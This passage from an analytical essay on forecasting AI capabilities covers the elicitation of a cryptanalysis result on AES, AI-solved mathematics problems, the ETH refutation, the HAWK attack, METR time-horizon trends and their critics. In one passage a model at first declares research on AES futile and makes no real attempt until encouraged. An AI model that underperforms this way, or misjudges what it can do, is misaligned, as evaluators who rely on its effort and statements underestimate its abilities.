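Adding a method to M can raise this number but never lower it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 12% of problems when asked directly, 31% after seeing examples and 58% when it writes out its working. A developer who tried only the first two methods would report 31%, which is accurate for the second method but well below what the model can do.

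Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a publishable result that depended on elicitation. A researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The standard version scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds. The first runs found nothing, which the model attributed to AES being "the most-studied block cipher in existence".

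The researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and so don't try. The model then rewrote the software that organised its work, adding instructions to look for new ideas, and found some for attacking six rounds of the cipher. The researcher then asked for an attack on seven. Over the next three days the model needed only three substantive prompts, which told it to stop looking for easy results and not to switch to another cipher. It then found a technique that made the previous best attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, because the victim would have to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

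Someone who had evaluated the model after the first runs would have concluded that it couldn't do original research on AES, and the model's own statements would have supported that conclusion. A model's opinion of what is possible is evidently poor evidence. It is harder to say how much the encouragement helped, because the software and the running time also changed. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, mentions similar folklore among mathematicians that adding "you got this!" to an open problem helps a model solve it.

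### Open problems in mathematics

In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described a "dream task" for AI in a computing magazine. A system would take one of Fortnow's research papers, fill in the details of its informal proofs and check them. Fortnow thought this was a long way off, partly because machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog Fortnow co-writes, repeats the passage and includes the admission that Fortnow had failed to imagine AI models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years.

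This is better evidence than the GPT-3 stories, because Fortnow, a specialist, had considered the question and published an answer. But he gave no date or probability, and he was not developing the models.

AI's mathematical abilities improved in stages, and each stage offered some evidence of what would come next. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected programs to get that good that quickly. Olympiad problems have known answers, so success at them would not necessarily carry over to research. Still, in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt treated Olympiad gold as a good baseline for what to expect from AI. The interview's title suggested that AI's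 mathematical abilities could remain "jagged", or uneven, for a long time.

According to Anthropic's cryptography post, by July 2026 researchers had used Google's Gemini to resolve several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. An OpenAI model had also resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used an internal version to solve ten major open problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens would have cost roughly $2,000 in total.

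On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) described this as more progress in theoretical computer science in one day than in the previous three decades. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in six months, while the earlier record was four in a whole year. That is sixteen times the record pace. One might suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for. But counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

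As late as August, evaluators thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated but found the acceleration hard to benchmark. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggested counting solutions to problems on older lists as a crude measure. By December the count had changed so much that even this measure was enough to show the acceleration.

### Who was surprised by the proofs

Mathematicians were surprised. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection begun two days after the October release, Tim Santens said one result had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his field in the solutions to two very different problems.

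Some of the surprise had little to do with AI and came from the mathematics itself. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives examples from theoretical computer science. Nobody seriously doubted that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, so the only surprise was that a machine had proved it. But the solution to the unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, was the opposite of what most experts expected, and would have surprised them just as much if a person had found it.

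There is much less evidence that OpenAI was surprised. Several of the manuscripts are dated 23 September, so the company knew those results about two weeks before the public did. It had also discussed the release with an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents two new theorems about prime numbers and a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with known answers. It doesn't compare these results with any earlier forecast. Pachocki linked the start of major mathematical results to a log-perplexity of 0.76 only after those results had appeared.

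The same announcement gives scores for older models on that tier, such as 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90% for Claude Fable 5, so Astra's score continued an existing rise. Anyone following the benchmark had reason to expect better mathematics, but couldn't tell from the scores how many open problems would be solved.

OpenAI probably couldn't predict which problems its model would solve either, which fits the pattern that Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave the model about 4,000 open problems. The 372 that OpenAI reported as solved, which included special cases as well as full solutions, were therefore about 9% of the total. The rate in an earlier announcement was 45%. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At that price, trying thousands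 of problems makes more sense than working out beforehand which ones the model can solve.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how hard it is to say exactly who expected what. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of three-term clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all hold. With n variables, there are 2^n possible combinations of true and false. For 100 variables, that is about 10^30, far too many to check one by one.

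Some methods are faster than checking every combination, but computer scientists generally believed that the time must still grow exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi made this precise by hypothesizing that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version holds that with long enough clauses, no algorithm can do much better than 2^n.

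On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that breaks this limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time. For clauses of any fixed length, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. To compare this with 2^(cn), divide both exponents by n. That leaves K × log log n / √(log n) on one side and c on the other. The first quantity shrinks towards zero as n grows, so however small c is, the new algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Both versions of the hypothesis are therefore false.

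The word "eventually" matters a great deal here. The table uses logarithms to base 2 and sets K to 1.

| Number of variables, n | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 4 / 4 = 1 |
| 2^64 | 6 / 8 = 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 8 / 16 = 0.5 |
| 2^1,024 | 10 / 32 = 0.31 |
| 2^1,048,576 | 20 / 1,024 = 0.02 |

No computer could store a formula with 2^256 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's constants that even its faster version checks every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The discovery changes what computer scientists can prove, but it doesn't help anyone solve 3-SAT problems in practice.

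A second company's AI made the same discovery, so the result wasn't a fluke of one model. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation by an internal Claude model, which found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Within days, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs, which suggests that people could find the idea once they knew to look for it.

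Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. They are unlikely to have built so much on an assumption they expected to fail. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed several assumptions that might not be true but that computer scientists would probably not disprove "in the near future". They included the strong version of the hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, another unproved assumption about hard problems.

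A decade later, AI refuted the first and proved the second in the same month. The 2016 remark is hard to count as a failed forecast, though. Fortnow may have meant less than ten years by the near future, and the forecast was only about computer scientists, not AI, and computer scientists did not disprove either assumption.

Fortnow has since made a prediction that will be easier to test, about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. A month earlier, Fortnow wrote that it needs new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own", and had given up predicting what AI would prove next. If an AI settles P versus NP in 2027, that will contradict a specialist's published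 view of what AI could do.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message came from its supposed sender. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers and submitted it to the US standards agency NIST. Experts at NIST and outside reviewers had examined it for two years when, in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack than those already known, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000.

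HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but they had not established whether an attacker could find one. The model found one, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but users would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, which removes much of the scheme's appeal.

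The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it, so a single copy might have missed the attack.

Anthropic calls the attack an expected result in one respect, because NIST runs its competition to expose weak candidates. Another candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. But this expectation is about signature schemes, and the company's post includes no forecast that a language model would find the weakness. Anthropic does say that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

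The attack also resembles the JavaScript case. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview and showed that it could find programming errors in cryptographic software. The company later reported that the same model could find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. So at least part of this surprise came from discovering an ability in a finished model, though this time the developer found it before its customers did.

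Anthropic and researchers at three universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for measuring this skill, at the same time as the attacks. The benchmark will help people forecast the next improvement, but it came too late to forecast this one. Anthropic also predicts in its post that academic cryptographers will soon struggle to check AI's discoveries as fast as it makes them. The company's experience supports this, since the model found the AES attack in a week and two researchers needed nearly a month to validate it.

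### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

Models can also be surprisingly bad at some tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

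The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models got between 96% and 98% of answers right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on repeated tries across all four variants, those five averaged 85.8%. The drop was much larger among weaker models. One solved nearly every family at least once but was consistently right on only 18.6%.

Arithmetic explains part of this drop. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time (0.97^4) and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Someone who knew the single-try scores could have predicted that consistency would be noticeably lower. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This makes it less surprising that systems able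 to prove major theorems make these mistakes, because a model can prove a theorem without having to see anything.

The benchmark can't show how common such failures are, because its makers selected for them. They began with mistakes that people had shared widely on social media, then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Such failures are surprising largely because we assume that anyone who can do hard mathematics can also count mugs, which is usually true of people.

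Claims about what AI can't do also go out of date quickly. SimpleBench is an earlier set of more than 200 everyday reasoning questions. The claim that ordinary people outperformed every model on it is now crossed out on its website. The nine human participants averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%.

### Surprise and inattention

A sceptic could argue that the people in all these stories were surprised because they hadn't been following the technology. Quanta Magazine reports, for example, that some mathematicians had dismissed AI models as too error-prone to be useful until the Olympiad results made them look again.

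Written forecasts would help show which abilities developers failed to foresee, because they let us measure surprise the same way we measure a language model's loss. If a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, the surprise is −ln p, which is 0.7 for an event given a 50% chance and 3.0 for one given 5%. None of the expectations described here included a probability, but some were much closer to forecasts than others.

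| Case | Expectation beforehand | What the surprise reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Python and JavaScript in GPT-3 | None in Amodei's account | Probably nobody had asked |
| Step-by-step prompting | None in Matuschak's account | A method people had not yet discovered |
| AI finding research proofs | Fortnow's published view in 2022 | A specialist had asked and expected much less |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | A working assumption since 1999 | A belief about mathematics, not about AI |
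| HAWK | Reviewers were looking for flaws | Anthropic's post gives no forecast of AI's part |
| Errors on easy questions | Examples already popular online | Makers selected questions for surprising failures |

The sceptic is right that several of these surprises came from inattention. OpenAI could have tested whether GPT-3 could write a web page, and by October 2026 mathematicians had had months of warning. But developers can't prevent such surprises just by deciding to pay more attention, because they can test only a tiny share of what users might try. If an untested ability is dangerous, it can do much the same harm whether the developer misjudged it or never thought of it.

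Inattention also can't explain Fortnow's mistake, since Fortnow had thought about the task in question. It doesn't explain the first AES runs either. The researcher had asked the right question, and the model was able to answer it, but it replied that there was nothing to find.

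## How forecasts made by extending trends have turned out

Many AI forecasts come from plotting some measure of ability against the release dates of past models, drawing a line through the points and extending it. This method doesn't use loss, and outsiders can apply it without any theory of how abilities arise. They only have to assume that progress will continue at the rate they measured. Enough of these forecasts have now reached their target dates to compare them with what happened.

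### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Most benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long trends because models go from almost 0% to almost 100% within a few years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale with no upper limit, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

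The team, most of them at METR, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how someone converted one data file into another and write a program that does the same. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software marks all the answers.

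METR timed professionals as they attempted the tasks, in more than 800 sessions totalling 2,529 hours. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as a task's length. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

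The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

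Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the horizon grew from two seconds to 110 minutes. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues extended that trend and projected that models would reach a month of human work, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the doubling time will hardly change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human timings as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled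 people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's later estimates put the first versions of GPT-4 at under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, so models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years.

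### A worked extrapolation

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, used a larger set of 228 tasks and gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. The doubling time depended on where the trend began. It was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A forecast for d days after the release of Opus 4.5 is

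horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(d / doubling time)

| Start of trend | Doubling time | February 2026 (75 days) | November 2026 (360 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 7 hours | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 8 hours | 36 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 hours | 88 hours |

In February METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. On 20 November it published new results in which recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites that figure from a report in The Information and also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

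If a working week is 40 hours, the trend since 2023 was almost exactly right. The trend since 2019 gave about half the reported figure, and the trend since 2024 gave about twice the reported figure.

This comparison makes the method look better than it was, because in January nobody knew which of the three trends to use. METR had also changed its tasks by November, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. The starting point was very uncertain too, with a confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 170 to 729 minutes. Extending the middle trend from that range gives a November forecast of 19 to 82 hours.

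### Forecasts that people recorded in advance

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, began 2025 thinking that a large jump was plausible because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finishing much larger training runs. The jump might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without a jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt found that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

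Greenblatt therefore lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. The new forecast assumed that the length of work models can do would double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. So far this looks too slow, because models that could do a week's work in November 2026 need only one more doubling, which would come in May 2027 even if it took 170 days.

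The scenario *AI 2027* made the opposite mistake. Its steeper curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so the horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months. It did not grow that fast, and an analysis of Opus 4.6 by METR (2026) implies that it was still only a little over an hour in February 2026.

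The curve was steep because the scenario assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. Small changes in that assumption can greatly change the forecast. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months (4 / 0.1). One of the main developers of the time horizon at METR (2026) warned in a January note on its limits that there is little data on how quickly doubling times shrink. In the timelines model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changing this one setting can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

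In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that adjusted the long-run trend by judgement. On 14 January, the trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 came weeks later and was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Cotra's new guess for that date was over 100 hours.

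Judged by the November figure, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March guess is too high by a factor of at least 2.5, though the year isn't over. The February estimate was weaker evidence of acceleration than it seemed, because the estimate's confidence interval included the forecasts from all three trends in the worked example. But Cotra had other reasons to revise the forecast. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months.

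Some forecasters expected the fast pace to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months and included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of the year. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, with no sign of that slowdown. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in several measures of capability and linked it to the first reasoning models in 2024. Two years later the faster pace had not worn off, though one might have expected it to if the cause was a one-off.

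The people who forecast scores on the MMLU exam in 2021 had also underestimated progress, as Cotra did in January.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when the best models can do nearly all of it. If the score is a percentage, the trend flattens close to 100% even when models are still improving. Time horizons have no such ceiling, but researchers need failures to estimate the 50% point, and models fail fewer tasks as they improve.

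In early 2026 METR's tasks included 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. None took longer than 30 hours, and people had actually been timed on only five. METR's March analysis shows how much the result for Opus 4.6 depended on small choices:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |

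The second row is counterintuitive because better results give a shorter horizon. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few odd failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Correcting those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The 7.2-hour figure is almost exactly what the slowest trend in the worked example gave for February. Someone who used only private tasks, which METR calls a reasonable choice, would have seen no acceleration.

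In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Forecasters then had to either trust the newest points, which might be noise, or leave them out and lose the best evidence about current progress.

In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe capabilities as improving fast and getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

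Adding longer tasks makes the scale usable again, but it is expensive. If five people each attempt a 100-hour task, METR must pay for 500 hours of work to get one point on the scale, a fifth of what it spent on all the original timings. Cotra also doubts that very long tasks measure the same thing. A year-long project usually consists of many smaller jobs, whereas debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and a horizon of a year would mean little. Cotra thinks dividing up the work probably won't succeed completely, because even well-organised projects benefit when everyone understands the whole.

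Open-ended tasks are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so the faster improvement in coding and mathematics is unsurprising.

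Forecasters can't extend a trend from a series of zeros. A developer whose small models all fail a benchmark has this problem, and so does someone who wants to know when AI will design a useful evaluation. The trend on software tasks helps predict this only if progress on those tasks carries over to designing evaluations.

### Ramez Naam's criticism

The writer Ramez Naam thinks time horizons inferred from benchmarks mostly don't carry over to AI use inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times the companies' figures.

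Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmark makers need tasks that a program can mark, so they choose clear-cut ones, while work inside a company is messy. The gap is also growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models, but thinks they should now change their minds.

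In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance on messy and tidy tasks had improved at similar rates.

A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or a little under three years if they double every 196 days. A widening gap would make the delay grow. The slow growth at OpenAI is therefore more damaging to the forecasts than the 33-fold ratio, but it covers only four months at one company. Agents' scores rose very quickly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where people rather than programs judge the work, which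 suggests that the gap is not widening.

Naam lists three objections to the comparison and still concludes that the charts are wrong.

Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. The index may not be the ideal measure, and the conversion surely adds error, but it would have to be wrong by five doublings to remove a 33-fold gap, which seems unlikely.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model available, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which match the benchmark estimate to the models each company was using. Naam complains that Anthropic has published much less about its internal use, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

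The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. At work, people sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as fixing a fault that won't reappear or getting a good result from a bad idea. METR's tasks are mostly ones that a person has completed. If a share q of a company's tasks is impossible, a model must succeed at 0.8 / (1 − q) of the others to reach 80% overall. With the same β of 0.86, the effect is:

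| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Unchanged |
| 10% | 89% | 2 times shorter |
| 15% | 94% | 5 times shorter |
| 19% | 99% | 32 times shorter |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon disappears, however good the model is. So a fairly ordinary rate of impossible tasks could produce nearly all of the gap with OpenAI. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive. With 19% of tasks impossible, it would be only 1.7 times shorter, so comparing 50% horizons would be a good test of this objection. A constant share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain the slower growth, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor every month. Growth would slow only if the share rose, perhaps because staff gave better models more ambitious work.

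Differences in how human time was measured could also explain part of the gap. When METR tested models on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and the models' performance matched the contractors' times. If OpenAI measures a task by how long its own experienced staff would need, the same model would have a much shorter horizon by OpenAI's measure than by METR's.

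A large gap probably remains after these corrections, since Hong's results don't depend on time horizons. METR has warned that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, and has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of office work, but it is weaker evidence that AI's progress on office work is slow.

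### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Eleven days before Naam's post, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts sharply in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather use it without human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

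They extended several trends besides their main model:

| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", on a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| How much AI speeds up researchers' work, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
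| Their main model, made to match METR's findings at Anthropic | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent. Most rely on recent data about Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of the company as their biggest source. They read it as showing that AI has made progress 1.7 times faster. If METR has overestimated AI's part in the acceleration, several of the dates would all move later. The February 2027 date already moves later when the model also has to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in that case.

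This is also a rare case in which forecasters had estimated the probability of an outcome that later surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, while Naam found that the same scenario's task horizons were over 100 times too long. Both can be true, because AI might speed up research by doing a great many short tasks quickly while still failing most long ones.

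Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts concern different events, so they don't show which date is right. A model could reach Cotra's 100 hours on METR's tasks and still be a poor replacement for a research team. Greenblatt expected that going from month-long tasks at 80% success to fully automated research engineering would probably take substantially more than a year. If that is right, a superhuman researcher in 2027 would require much faster progress than the software trend alone implies.

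### The direction and size of the errors

The errors in these forecasts went both ways:

| Forecast of the time horizon | Predicted | Reported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's possible jump, August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.5 times too high |
| *AI 2027*, end of 2025 (80% success) | 4 hours | About 1 hour | About 4 times too high |
| Trend since 2019, November 2026 | 19 hours | About 40 hours | 2.1 times too low |
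| Trend since 2023, November 2026 | 36 hours | About 40 hours | 1.1 times too low |
| Trend since 2024, November 2026 | 88 hours | About 40 hours | 2.2 times too high |
| Cotra in January, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours | 1.7 times too low |
| Cotra in March, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours | At least 2.5 times too high |

Greenblatt had called the jump plausible but not likely, so the first row shows a scenario that didn't happen, not a failed prediction. The *AI 2027* figure is for the end of 2025, while the result beside it is from February 2026, which if anything makes the error look smaller.

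Forecasts based on the long-run rate came out too low, and those that added a jump or a continuing acceleration came out too high. An error of a factor of two equals one doubling, or three to seven months of progress at the rates METR has measured. The largest error in the table amounts to 14 months at most. Forecasts this accurate are useful to a government deciding when to have safeguards ready.

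Judgement has not clearly beaten simple trends. Cotra's small adjustment in January improved on the long-run trend, but the much larger one in March overshot. The best forecast in the table is a straight line through the models since 2023, which can be drawn without any opinion about reinforcement learning or automation. But choosing 2023 over 2019 or 2024 is itself a judgement, and the data available in January didn't favour it. A forecaster who had drawn all three lines and reported the whole range, 19 to 88 hours, would have been right but much less precise.

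This record is short, covering one kind of task and only two years of results, and the later forecasts share most of their data. The trends were also least useful for predicting the events that surprised people most. Nobody could have predicted from a 40-hour horizon on software tasks how much METR would find that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, or that METR's staff would consider none of the evaluations designed by models worth using.

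## How AI's trajectory compares with those of earlier technologies

Like AI, earlier technologies have improved at steady rates, jumped ahead of trend and surprised their inventors. Engineers and economists were extending trend lines for them long before anyone did so for AI, and have checked the results across dozens of products. This record helps to test the claim that AI is a new kind of technology because its overall improvement is predictable but its particular abilities are surprising.

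### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of building a particular aeroplane fell as a power law of the number built:

cost of unit number x = c₁ × x^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly costs fall. If b is 0.32, every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. If the first aeroplane costs $1 million, the second would cost $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000.

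The scaling laws of 2020 have the same mathematical form as Wright's law, with the number of parameters in place of the number of aeroplanes built, and loss in place of cost. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Scaling laws are similarly limited to a fixed training recipe.

Moore's law uses the calendar instead. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, apply the same idea to the cost of any technology:

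p_t = p₀ × e^(μt)

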